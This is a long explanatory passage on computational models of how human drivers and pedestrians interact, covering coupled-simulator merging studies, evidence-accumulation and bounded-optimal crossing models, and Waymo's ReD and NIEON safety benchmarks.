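When researchers study merging from traffic recordings, they have to infer how drivers used their pedals from the cars' positions, and they can't control how the cars start out. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of volunteers, aged 25 on average, instead merged with each other on linked computers.

Each person saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one of them with gas and brake pedals, but could not steer. The two sat in the same room, separated by a partition, and wore noise-cancelling headsets that played music, so they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. The cars first drove through a 50-metre tunnel at constant speed while the drivers watched. The drivers gained control when both cars had left the tunnel, and then had 50 metres before the two roads merged.

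Drivers were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and neither had right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed, and after a collision both drivers had to wait 20 seconds. If neither did anything, the cars always collided. The 11 starting conditions differed in how far ahead one car would be at the merge point (0, 2 or 4 metres) and in whether one car was 0.8 metres per second faster. Each pair went through every condition ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

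Only 28 of these ended in a collision. When the cars started out even, each side went first about half the time. In five of the ten uneven conditions, all nine pairs produced the same winner every time, and in a sixth there was one exception. The remaining four had a clear favourite. Siebinga and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the left driver's chance of going first:

log odds = −0.32 + 1.15 × projected lead in metres − 3.41 × speed advantage in metres per second

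At equal speeds, a left driver with a projected lead of 4 metres goes first 99% of the time. If that driver is also 0.8 metres per second faster, the figure drops to 82%. Speed is a disadvantage because a faster car has to start further back to be due at the merge point at the same moment as a slower one. If cars travelling at 10.4 and 9.6 metres per second are due there together, the slower one is nearly 4 metres ahead when the drivers gain control, and it usually goes first.

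In the slip-road game, drivers couldn't tell from the rewards which of the two lopsided equilibria they were in. In the merging experiment, a few metres' lead was usually enough to settle who went first. In most merges without a collision, one driver began by accelerating and the other by braking, as if they had already agreed on the order. Siebinga and colleagues attribute this to a shared mental model. It may partly be habit, since each participant merged with the same partner 110 times.

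The lead also affected how long the conflict lasted. The researchers measured this as the time until the cars would no longer collide if both held their current speed. They estimated 1.6 seconds for an even start, and 0.6 seconds when the cars are equally fast and the driver with a 4-metre lead goes first.

### Straight lines in the speed traces

The most important finding for driver models is that people tended to choose an acceleration, hold it, and then switch abruptly to another. Graphs of their speed over time tended to show straight lines with sharp corners. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise. Drivers seem to look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it no longer is, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

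The straight traces are good evidence against a driver who adjusts the pedal at every moment to minimise the squared difference from a preferred speed, as in the replicated model, because that would produce curves. They are weaker evidence against level-k drivers. Those in the highway and intersection simulators choose from six or seven fixed actions, and one who picks "decelerate" eight times in a row also produces a straight trace. Quantal errors are harder to reconcile with the traces, because a driver who draws a new action at random every fraction of a second would keep switching pedals unless one action was much better than the rest.

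### A driver who waits for a reason to replan

In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), the same researchers turned this idea into a model. Each driver has a plan, which is a single constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The driver chooses it to minimise

cost = sum over the six seconds of (speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²

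The cost contains nothing about collisions. Safety enters as a limit on the risk that the driver accepts.

To judge that risk, the driver needs a belief about where the other car will be. The driver sees the other car's position and acceleration exactly and its speed with random error, and assumes that it will keep its average acceleration from the past four seconds. The belief is a spread of possible positions that widens with time, and widens faster if the other car has been behaving inconsistently. It gives equal weight to a narrower spread for ordinary driving and a broader one for surprises such as an emergency stop. The perceived risk is the probability, under this belief, that the two cars will overlap if the driver carries out the current plan.

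Three events make the driver replan:

- The risk rises above an upper threshold. The driver then looks for an acceleration that brings it below 80% of a lower threshold.
- The risk stays under the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds. The driver takes the conflict to be over and returns towards the preferred speed.
- The car reaches the preferred speed while accelerating or braking.

If no acceleration is safe enough, a driver who is behind brakes fully and one who is ahead accelerates fully. Each driver has personal thresholds, which also shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed, because a driver who is behind usually has more responsibility to act. The fitted upper thresholds lie between 49% and 74%. These are higher than the chance of crashing a driver would really accept, because they assume that the driver will stick to the plan and that the other car will carry on much as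 before. Waymo's Reference Driver, a later model, also replans only when something triggers it, but its trigger is accumulated surprise.

### One encounter, step by step

The third pair in the experiment had an upper threshold of 49% for the left driver and 63% for the right. One example is an even start, with both cars at 10 metres per second.

1. On leaving the tunnel, each driver plans to hold that speed and reach the merge point in five seconds.
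2. Each expects the other to do roughly the same. The typical error in the other car's expected acceleration is 0.33 m/s², which adds up to 4.2 metres after five seconds, or 7.2 metres for the broader spread. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so they overlap if they arrive within 4.5 metres of each other. The probability of that is about 59%.
3. This is above the left driver's threshold but below the right driver's, so only the left driver replans.
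4. The left driver's lower threshold is 5.8%, so the new plan has to bring the risk below 4.6%. Speeding up and slowing down would be equally good, but say the left driver slightly overestimates the other car's speed. Braking then needs less effort, and the driver brakes at about 1.1 m/s², enough to be roughly 14 metres behind when the other car reaches the merge point.
5. A second and a half later, the right driver has seen the left car slow down and expects it to be about 9.5 metres behind at the merge point. The sudden braking has made the left car harder to predict, but the perceived risk still falls to about 15%. The right driver has done nothing and no longer needs to.
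6. When the left driver's risk has been below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the left driver replans again and gently speeds up behind the other car.

These are rough figures for the moment when the right car reaches the merge point. The published formula for the growing spread has mismatched units, so the figures are based on the standard equation for motion at constant acceleration instead. They agree with the behaviour of the real pair, in which the left driver usually braked and the right driver barely changed speed.

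### How closely the model matched

Siebinga and colleagues simulated all 990 merges. The model produced 29 collisions, and the human drivers had 28. Excluding collisions, the average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres in the experiment. The simulated speed traces had the same straight lines and corners as the human ones, but the simulated drivers' largest departures from their initial speed were on average 0.31 metres per second greater. As in the experiment, a longer projected lead made a driver more likely to go first and a higher speed made it less likely, though the effect of speed was too weak in the model. The starting conditions also had a similar effect on the time needed to resolve a conflict in the model and the experiment.

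The model matched the averages better than the individual cases. It was only loosely right about which pairs and conditions had large gaps, and it tended to make small gaps too big and large ones too small. In two of ten runs of one condition, the simulated left driver of the first pair sped up, then switched to braking just after the right driver had begun to brake in response. Both cars slowed down and the left one stopped completely, which never happened with human drivers. Some real pairs misread each other in a similar way, but they either recovered with a smaller change of speed or collided.

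The comparison only partly tests the model, because the researchers fitted some of the model to the same data. They set each driver's thresholds using only the driver's change of speed in the first second of each merge, so they did not fit the gaps or collisions directly. But ten other settings were the same for every driver, and the researchers tuned some of these by hand to make the model's behaviour resemble the human data. They also held back no pairs or conditions, so we don't know how well the model would predict a new driver's behaviour.

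Who goes first is easy to predict here. In eight of the ten uneven conditions, one car was already ahead when the drivers gained control, and that car usually or nearly always went first. A simple rule that the car ahead goes first would predict most of these merges correctly, without any beliefs or thresholds. The gaps and speed traces are a harder test of the model and better evidence for it.

### What changes without best response

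The model explains several behaviours that a best-response driver doesn't produce naturally. One driver can stay passive while the other makes all the adjustments, because their thresholds differ. Pedal inputs stay constant until something triggers a new plan. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes an earlier version of the model, in which following distances grew with speed although no one had programmed them to. A game-theoretic model could reproduce the passive driver by giving the two drivers different rewards, but it would need a further assumption to explain why drivers hold an acceleration for seconds at a time.

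These drivers still optimise whenever they replan, minimising a cost subject to a limit on risk. They differ from the drivers in Sadigh and colleagues' controller in when they optimise and in what they expect of the other car. Sadigh's modelled person knows the AV's next few actions and chooses the best response to them. Siebinga's driver extrapolates from the other car's recent movement, without considering what the other driver wants or how they will react. Of the level-k drivers, it most resembles level 1, which assumes the other cars will carry on as they are. But a level-1 driver keeps that assumption throughout, while Siebinga's updates its forecast twenty times a second.

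In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) criticises game theory for assuming that players are rational and do not communicate. This criticism fits Nash equilibrium and perfect best response better than it fits bounded models. Quantal response models assume that drivers make errors, and the AV of Tian and colleagues uses other cars' movements to predict what their drivers will do. Siebinga and colleagues also did not test a level-k or quantal response model on their 990 merges. Their data show that a model without best response can describe these drivers well, but not that it describes them better than a bounded game would.

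The experiment left much of real merging untested. The 18 participants were mostly young and saw the road from above, which makes speeds easier to judge. There was no steering, indicators, right of way or third car. On a real slip road, a driver may expect the other car either to brake or to change lanes. The model can't represent this because its belief has a single peak, around the other car continuing its current movement. Siebinga and colleagues say the model would need modifying to handle lane changes, or intersections where cars turn.

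Thresholds are also hard to measure. A driver who ignores a perceived risk of 59% must have an upper threshold above that, but it could be 60% or 90%, and it can't be inferred from how strongly the driver eventually reacts. Estimating it more precisely takes many encounters with different levels of risk. The simulator provided 110 encounters per person, whereas the drone recordings from Germany follow each car for only 14 seconds on average.

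## Which limits are needed to explain encounters between drivers and pedestrians

Siebinga and colleagues tested one complete model of merging against human behaviour, so they can't tell which of its assumptions are necessary. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, switched assumptions on and off in a model of a driver and a pedestrian who meet at a crossing. To behave as people do, the modelled pair needed imprecise vision and decisions that build up gradually. Each also had to look more than half a second ahead and consider how the other would respond.

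### Five behaviours to reproduce

Markkula and colleagues did not start by fitting a data set. They started from five behaviours that earlier observers had reported:

- Priority assertion: a driver who intends to go first speeds up.
- Short-stopping: a yielding driver brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
- Yield acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a yielding car.
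- Gap acceptance hesitation: a pedestrian does the same in front of a car that isn't yielding.
- Early yield acceptance: a pedestrian starts to cross before the yielding car has stopped.

The researchers tested 36 variants of the model without randomness, 10 simple variants with randomness, and 24 that combined the successful ones. They tried ten values for each parameter, which gave up to 100,000 combinations for a single variant. If a behaviour appeared in only a few of these combinations, they counted it as weak evidence for that variant.

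### How far ahead people look

In every variant, drivers and pedestrians change speed in separate steps and choose the step that seems most valuable. The straight lines in the speed traces from the merging experiment are consistent with this, but the study can't show that separate steps are necessary, because no variant leaves them out.

The reward at any moment is

reward = k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²

where v is speed, a is acceleration and the k's are constants. Progress earns reward, while high speed and strong acceleration cost effort and comfort. In the simplest variant, a person predicts the situation half a second ahead and scores only that moment, with penalties for being on a collision course or breaking a priority rule. This reproduced yield acceptance hesitation and early yield acceptance, but none of the other three behaviours.

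In the far-sighted version, a person imagines passing first and passing second. The value of each future is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less, minus a penalty if it breaks a priority rule. An action has the value of the better of the two futures that could follow it. A yielding driver now has a reason to want the pedestrian to cross soon, because the driver can then start moving again.

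### What the other person will do

The driver still has to judge whether braking harder would make the pedestrian cross:

value of action a = sum over b of P(b | a) × V(a | b)

Here b is what the other person does (pass first or second), P(b | a) is how likely that seems after action a, and V(a | b) is what a is then worth. The belief P(b | a) combines what would be good for the other person with what they appear to be doing:

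P(b | a) is proportional to exp(β × value of b to the other person after a + evidence for b)

new evidence for b = (1 − Δt/T₁) × old evidence + (Δt/T₂) × ln p

The first formula applies quantal response to the other person, with β as the sharpness. In the second, p is the probability of the other person's latest movement if they are doing b, Δt is the length of a time step, T₁ sets how quickly old evidence fades, and T₂ is the time one update takes.

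Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is braking gently, just enough to stop at the crossing. Crossing is worth 0.3 to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 0.2. If β is 5 and there is no other evidence yet, the driver estimates a 62% chance that the pedestrian will cross. Braking harder would change the pedestrian's values to 0.6 and 0.1, and raise the chance to 92%. For the driver, a prompt crossing is worth 0.5 after gentle braking and 0.45 after hard braking, while the pedestrian waiting is worth −0.1 in both cases. Gentle braking is therefore worth 0.27 on average and hard braking 0.41, so the driver brakes hard and stops short of the crossing. A driver who thought the chance was 62% however they braked would value hard braking at only 0.24, and would brake gently.

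Adding beliefs to the short-sighted model produced gap acceptance hesitation in some variants, but never short-stopping or priority assertion. Combining far-sighted values with a belief that responds to one's own actions produced every behaviour except gap acceptance hesitation, although priority assertion was weaker than in real drivers. The reasoning is not very deep, because the driver considers how the pedestrian will respond, as the controller of Sadigh and colleagues does, but not what the pedestrian believes about the driver.

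### Errors of sight and errors of choice

To explain gap acceptance hesitation as well, the researchers added two kinds of random error. Errors in how much an action seems to be worth, which can also produce quantal response, made pedestrians walk a little faster or slower at random but gave them no tendency to slow down for the car. Errors in where the car appears to be did produce the hesitation. A car that seems four seconds away may really be three or five seconds away. The pedestrian gains little if it is five but may be hit if it is three, so slowing down looks better on average.

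Two further assumptions concern how people handle uncertain information over time. In Bayesian filtering, a person combines each noisy glimpse with what earlier glimpses led them to expect, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. The researchers used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. In evidence accumulation, a person lets the value of an action build up before acting on it:

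accumulated value = (1 − Δt/T) × previous accumulated value + (Δt/T) × current value

The person changes action when the accumulated value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on by more than a threshold. Suppose Δt is 0.1 seconds, T is 0.5 seconds and the threshold is 0.3. If stepping out suddenly becomes worth 0.5 more than waiting, the pedestrian decides to step out after 0.5 seconds. If it becomes worth only 0.35 more, the decision takes 0.9 seconds, and if it becomes worth only 0.25 more, the pedestrian never steps out.

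The evidence for these two assumptions comes from an experiment with 7,200 trials, in which 60 people in a virtual-reality room decided whether to cross between two approaching cars. When the second car yielded, people tended to cross either early or when it had almost stopped. Only model variants with both filtering and accumulation predicted this pattern, although others had passed the earlier tests. An extra penalty for looming, the rapid growth of an approaching car in a person's view, was not crucial.

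The researchers then paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians in linked simulators, for 1,280 encounters. The simplest successful variant accurately predicted how the number of seconds between the car and the crossing point at the start, and the presence of a zebra crossing, affected who passed first. The researchers had not fitted it to either experiment. However, they tested only this variant on the pairs, so a simpler one might have done equally well. They also excluded parameter settings at which a driver or pedestrian got stuck at a standstill.

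### Acting as well as noisy sight allows

This model needs a separate formula for each mental step. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan, Markkula and colleagues, 2024) specifies only the pedestrian's limits and rewards, and uses reinforcement learning to find the policy. Its model is bounded-optimal, meaning the pedestrian sees imperfectly but makes the best possible use of what they see.

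The pedestrian judges distance from how far below the horizon the car appears, with a random error in that angle. For someone standing at the crossing point, the typical error in distance is

error = d − h / tan(arctan(h / d) + σ)

where d is the true distance, h is eye height (1.6 metres) and σ is the typical error in the angle. The table uses a σ of 0.01 radians, slightly more than the width of the full moon.

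| Distance to the car | Angle below the horizon | Typical error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.1° | 0.6 m |
| 20 m | 4.6° | 2.2 m |
| 40 m | 2.3° | 8.0 m |
| 60 m | 1.5° | 16.4 m |

The error is 13 times as large for a car four times as far away, because at a distance a tiny change in angle corresponds to a long stretch of road.

The data are 280 decisions from an earlier experiment, in which 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets pressed a button when they felt safe to cross in 14 situations. The modelled pedestrian earns 20 points for crossing and loses 20 for a collision, with a small penalty for taking time. In some versions of the model, the pedestrian also loses points for crossing in front of a looming car.

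| Modelled pedestrian | Free parameters | Akaike criterion | Average error in mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sight, no looming cost | 0 | 2,578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming cost only | 20 | 1,227 | 0.94 s |
| Noisy sight only | 20 | 1,215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | 1,146 | 0.34 s |
| Both, same values for everyone | 2 | 1,098 | 0.36 s |

With perfect sight, the simulated pedestrian crosses at once whenever there is time, but real people don't. The version with the same parameter values for everyone scores best on the Akaike criterion, so these data give little reason to model individual differences. Looming matters in this model, although Markkula and colleagues could do without it. Their far-sighted pedestrians already have a reason to keep clear of the car. Without the looming cost, the pedestrian in this model treats a narrow escape and a comfortable crossing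 alike.

Pedestrians accept the same time gap more readily when the car is faster, and therefore further away. Earlier researchers described this as a bias. Wang and colleagues argue that it is a rational adaptation to noisy vision, because their simulated pedestrian learned to do it too, but they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why.

The error in distance alone would make pedestrians more cautious towards fast cars. With a σ of 0.01 and a gap of 4.6 seconds, it amounts to 1.3 seconds of travel for a car at 50 km/h but only 0.8 seconds for one at 25 km/h. The extra caution towards slow cars may come from the Kalman filter, which starts with the same uncertainty about every car's speed. Judging by the speeds in the experiment, that uncertainty is about 3.4 metres per second, or half the slower car's speed and a quarter of the faster one's. If the filter is the cause, the extra caution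 depends on what pedestrians expect as well as on how well they see.

The fitted noise isn't a measure of eyesight either. The smallest nonzero value the researchers tried was 0.1, which is nearly 6 degrees if the unit is radians, as the formula implies. A car 40 metres away is only 2.3 degrees below the horizon, less than half that.

### Random error or fixed bins

Noisy vision leads to different mistakes from sorting distances into fixed bins, as the highway simulators do. The bins of Li and colleagues treat cars 22 and 41 metres away alike. A driver with eyes 1.2 metres above the road and a σ of 0.01 would misjudge which of these cars is nearer in only about 4% of single glances, but would misjudge the nearer car as "close" in almost 40%.

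Looking again also helps a driver with noisy sight, because the errors partly cancel out. It doesn't help a driver who sees in bins if the scene is stationary, because everything falls into the same bins as before. In the filtered models, people also know how uncertain they are and can wait for a better view. Random error therefore seems more lifelike, and it fits the Californian result that exact distances worked better than bins. But none of these studies compared noise with bins while keeping everything else the same.

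### When both people learn

The car in the headset experiment did not react to the pedestrian, whereas Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a driver and a pedestrian together, so that each learned to respond to the other, in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*. This is closer to an equilibrium between people with limited perception and movement than to level-k reasoning, because neither agent assumes that the other thinks less deeply.

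Besides noisy sight, the model includes limits on movement. Pedestrians can change speed only between steps, and each change costs effort. A driver's acceleration moves only part of the way towards its target at each time step:

new acceleration = old acceleration + (target − old acceleration) / w

A larger w makes the response slower. The researchers compared four versions against 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds, and added a fifth model that learned to copy the recorded actions. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

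| Limits in the model | Mismatch in behaviour | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 5.17 m |
| Sight only | 3.28 | 4.60 m |
| Movement only | 3.19 | 5.61 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m |
| Copying the recordings | 3.92 | 5.92 m |

Without limits on movement, simulated pedestrians always rushed across first and drivers never yielded. With those limits but perfect sight, drivers braked too early and too sharply, and adding noise made their braking more realistic. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers fitted them to two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. But in encounters where the real driver had passed first, the best model usually had the pedestrian cross first. Each switch also covers several assumptions, so the results don't show the separate effects of noise and the direction of the pedestrian's gaze, for example.

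Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, applied the approach to streets with several lanes. Their simulated pedestrian notices at most two approaching cars per lane, within 70 metres, and chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It broadly reproduces ten known behaviours, such as crossing lane by lane in dense traffic. Cars hit it in 7.5% of runs, compared with 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator, but both rates are far higher than in real life. The researchers did not remove the limits one at a time, so the study can't show which limits the behaviours depend on.

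### From pedestrians to other drivers

Markkula and colleagues point out that drivers show behaviours similar to the five at the crossing when they deal with one another. The evidence that the same mechanisms are responsible is strongest for gradual decisions. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic, including left turns, overtaking and braking. Several found that accumulation explains the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what a person sees at that moment. Accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and most of the publications tested them only on the data used to fit them. The reviewers also had a stake in the subject, since 23 of the 28 publications were co-authored by at least one of them.

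*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) reports a driving experiment on left turns across oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often. They took longer to respond when the oncoming car was further away in time, but not when it was further away in distance.

Perceptual noise that grows with distance should affect drivers at least as much as pedestrians, because drivers' eyes are usually lower. At 40 metres, reducing eye height from 1.6 to 1.2 metres raises the typical error in judged distance from 8 to 10 metres. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses similar noise and a Kalman filter to model drivers who have just taken back control of a car, and justifies the noise partly by its use in pedestrian models.

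It is less clear whether drivers need beliefs about each other's intentions. The simulated drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' merging model only extrapolate the other car's movement, yet they match the average behaviour of real pairs well. However, that comparison did not cover behaviour like short-stopping, such as braking early to invite the other driver to go first. Markkula and colleagues needed beliefs about intentions to explain this kind of behaviour.

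*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* interprets the pedestrian study as evidence against simple rational models. The study is evidence against the model that looks half a second ahead, but the successful variants still choose the action with the highest estimated value, and they do better partly because they look further ahead.

The far-sighted model is practical because a crossing has only two possible outcomes. Two cars meeting at a slip road also have only two, so the model could in principle work there. But three cars could pass in six orders, and each driver would need beliefs about two other people.

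## Waymo's Reference Driver

The pedestrian studies needed noisy sight and decisions that build up gradually, and both also help explain how drivers behave in an emergency. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) combined them in a model of a driver who has to brake or swerve when another car does something unexpected, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Three of the seven researchers worked at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo, which calls the model Reference Driver, or ReD. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026.

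Waymo uses ReD as a benchmark, comparing how well its AV and the modelled human avoid a crash, whereas Li and colleagues used modelled drivers as traffic for an AV to handle. Errors in the model therefore have a different consequence, because a benchmark driver who crashes too easily makes the AV look safer than it is.

### A driver who avoids surprise

ReD is based on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep surprise low. Under this theory, a driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and hit nothing, and drives to fulfil those expectations.

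In the model, p(o) is high for observations o that the driver prefers. Surprise is −ln p(o), so it is large for observations the driver doesn't want. The driver looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value), summed over the next six seconds

pragmatic value = average of ln p(o) over the futures the driver predicts

The epistemic value measures how much the driver can expect to learn, for example by getting a better view around a parked lorry.

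The pragmatic value works like the reward in the other models. In each time step of 0.2 seconds, the simulated driver loses 50 points for driving 5 m/s below its preferred speed and 1,250 for braking at 5 m/s². It loses 1,000 points for being in an oncoming lane, 15,000 for leaving the road, and 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s. When the researchers removed the epistemic value, the driver's behaviour hardly changed, and they acknowledge that the model without it resembles an established method from control engineering. One can therefore use the model without accepting Friston's theory.

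### From a braking car to a foot on the pedal

The driver does not observe distance and speed directly. What the driver sees is the angle that the other car fills in their view, and its looming, or how fast this angle grows. For a car of width w at distance D, closing at speed u,

looming ≈ wu / D²

The driver can't detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide at a distance of D metres, the closing speed must exceed 0.00125 × D² metres per second for the driver to detect the looming.

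| Distance to the car ahead | Smallest closing speed the driver can detect | Delay if the car ahead starts to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.4 s |
| 50 m | 3.1 m/s | 0.8 s |
| 100 m | 12.5 m/s | 2.0 s |

The delays account for the shrinking distance and are based on the assumption that the car ahead takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full braking of 6 m/s², as in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, an earlier version of the work.

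The driver then imagines 75 possible futures for the other car, with random changes in its steering and acceleration. Any oncoming car could swerve at any moment, and a driver who took every such future seriously could not drive, so the model gives more weight to futures in which others obey the rules. In the earlier version, a future with the oncoming car in the wrong lane had a fiftieth of the weight of one in which it kept to its own. Without this bias, modelled drivers braked or moved aside for an oncoming car that stayed in its lane. But once another car has broken a rule, the driver no longer assumes it will obey.

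To decide whether to replan, the driver compares the current plan with the best imaginable outcome. The shortfall is the surprise, and it accumulates:

new total = old total + λ × surprise

The constant λ is about 0.0000011, and the driver makes a new plan when the total reaches 1. Suppose the current plan leads to a crash at 10 metres per second in three seconds. Every time step after the crash counts as a loss of 10,000 points, so the surprise starts at 150,000 and grows as the crash gets nearer. The total reaches 1 after 1.2 seconds. If only half of the imagined futures end in the crash, the total takes two seconds to reach 1, which leaves one second to act. Siebinga's driver replans as soon as the perceived risk crosses a threshold, whereas this one can tolerate a moderate risk for a while before replanning.

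A new plan specifies acceleration and steering for each of the next 30 time steps. The driver tries 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, and draws 100 new ones that resemble them. After ten rounds, the driver adopts the best plan found, which may not be the best possible. If the plan calls for braking while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, moving the foot takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one run, the driver was travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car braked. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals, for a response time of 1.4 seconds.

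### Tests against people

Schumann and colleagues first simulated a car braking ahead of the modelled driver, running each of 28 combinations of speed and following gap 32 times. The modelled driver responded later when the gap was longer, which closely matched a meta-analysis of published human response times. It also braked harder in more urgent situations, as drivers did in recordings of real traffic. It crashed only at the shortest gap, half a second, for which there are no human data. There is also too little published evidence on when people swerve instead of braking to properly test how the model chooses between the two.

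The next test used an experiment at the University of Leeds, in which an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane. The researchers ran each of three variants 64 times and compared the results with those of 21 or 22 people.

| Path of the oncoming car | What most people did | What the modelled driver did |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, crossing in front of the driver | Steered towards the opposite lane | Usually did the same |
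| Medium, heading straight for the driver | Collided | Collided in 82.3% of runs |
| Shallow, only partly entering the lane | Steered towards the shoulder | Usually did the same, but collided in 6.3% of runs |

People generally took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond, including the roughly 3.3 seconds the oncoming car needed to reach the centre line. The model's median times were in the same range, but people steered sooner when the incursion was shallower, and the modelled driver didn't. In the shallow variant, it typically steered at least half a second later than they did. The researchers suspect that many people facing a steep incursion braked first and steered only at the end, while their model relied more on steering.

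The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to reproduce these two situations, so they tested it on a third without changing any settings. In an experiment in Guelph, Canada, people were driving towards a green light when a car from the right turned into their lane on red without giving way. In one variant, the car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the driver was about four seconds away. In the other, it never stopped, and its speed was set so it would cross the line when the driver was about 1.5 seconds from the intersection.

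The researchers ran the modelled driver 96 times in each variant and compared it with 26 people, using only each person's first encounter because people soon learned to expect the conflict. Both the people and the modelled driver avoided most collisions when the car had been waiting, and often collided when it hadn't stopped. Their median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of each other. In the harder variant, the modelled driver collided slightly less often than the people did, possibly because about a tenth of the people crashed without reacting, perhaps through distraction.

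This is the best evidence for the model, since most of its rivals have only reproduced the data used to fit them. But the model was still partly tailored to the test, because the researchers program the relevant traffic rule separately for each situation. For the intersection, they had to program the driver to expect the turning car to yield. When they removed parts of the model one at a time, they found that this expectation matters a great deal.

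| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Gradual build-up of surprise | Reacts much faster and avoids every crash with the car that doesn't stop, but usually crashes in the shallow incursion |
| Random variation in the other car's imagined futures | Avoids every crash in the incursion and intersection tests, but mostly swerves the same way whatever the other car's path |
| Expectation that others obey the rules | Avoids nearly every crash at the intersection |
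| Looming threshold | Brakes earlier than people when the gap is long |
| Pedal delay | Brakes 0.2 seconds earlier |

Without the gradual build-up, the driver in the shallow incursion braked to a standstill before it was clear which side was safe, and could then no longer steer out of the way. In several other cases, removing a limit made the driver safer but less like a person. Schumann and colleagues warn that part of this safety depends on hindsight. A driver who confidently swerves into the opposite lane escapes if the oncoming car keeps going, but may hit that car if it turns back into its lane.

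### Ten times as many plans

The modelled driver is also limited in how many plans it can consider. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many, with the same eyesight, expectations and preferences, collisions fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium incursion and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow one. More than a third of the medium crashes therefore happened because the driver's search was too short to find a better plan. The remaining crashes must have had other causes, such as uncertainty about where the oncoming car was going.

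This limit differs from a level-k driver's mistaken beliefs, because this driver can have a reasonable idea of the danger and still not find a way to avoid it in time.

It is less certain that people crash for the same reason. The medium variant had only about 22 people, so the human crash rate has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. In a separate check, Schumann and colleagues varied the number of plans, and the overall fit to human behaviour did not change significantly. A driver who searches thoroughly might have similar crashes if the imagined futures had more random variation.

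The number of plans can change whether an AV beats the benchmark. An AV that crashed in 60% of medium incursions would do better than ReD as published, but worse than the version with ten times as many plans.

### NIEON and the fatal crashes in Chandler

Before ReD, Waymo used a simpler benchmark called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), which mainly models when a driver reacts. Laboratory studies measure reaction time from the moment a brake light comes on, but on the road there is often no such moment, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes. NIEON measures reaction time from when events violate the driver's expectations, and its modelled driver reacts faster when a situation develops faster. In *Benchmarking AV Safety*, Waymo acknowledges that no human is always as attentive as this modelled driver, and presents NIEON as a higher standard than the average driver.

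Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated 16 conflicts in which a driver had to respond to somebody else's sudden mistake. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, leaving less than half as much as NIEON, which removed 84%. The risk was lower with Waymo's system in every conflict.

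A difference of two crashes is small, and 16 conflicts in one city are weak evidence about rarer dangers. The comparison also covers only the emergency itself because, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, NIEON starts with whatever the AV was doing before the conflict, including its speed and position. This can be unfair to the AV. In an earlier Waymo study, the AV prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early for a turning car, and NIEON comparisons don't count that. But they also don't penalise an AV for driving into a situation that a careful person would have avoided.

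Waymo uses this kind of comparison to judge whether its system is acceptable. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe a large set of simulated emergencies in which a model of a non-impaired, attentive human driver helps set the pass mark. They report results for Waymo's services in San Francisco and Phoenix.

### A child in Santa Monica

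On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The child reported minor injuries.

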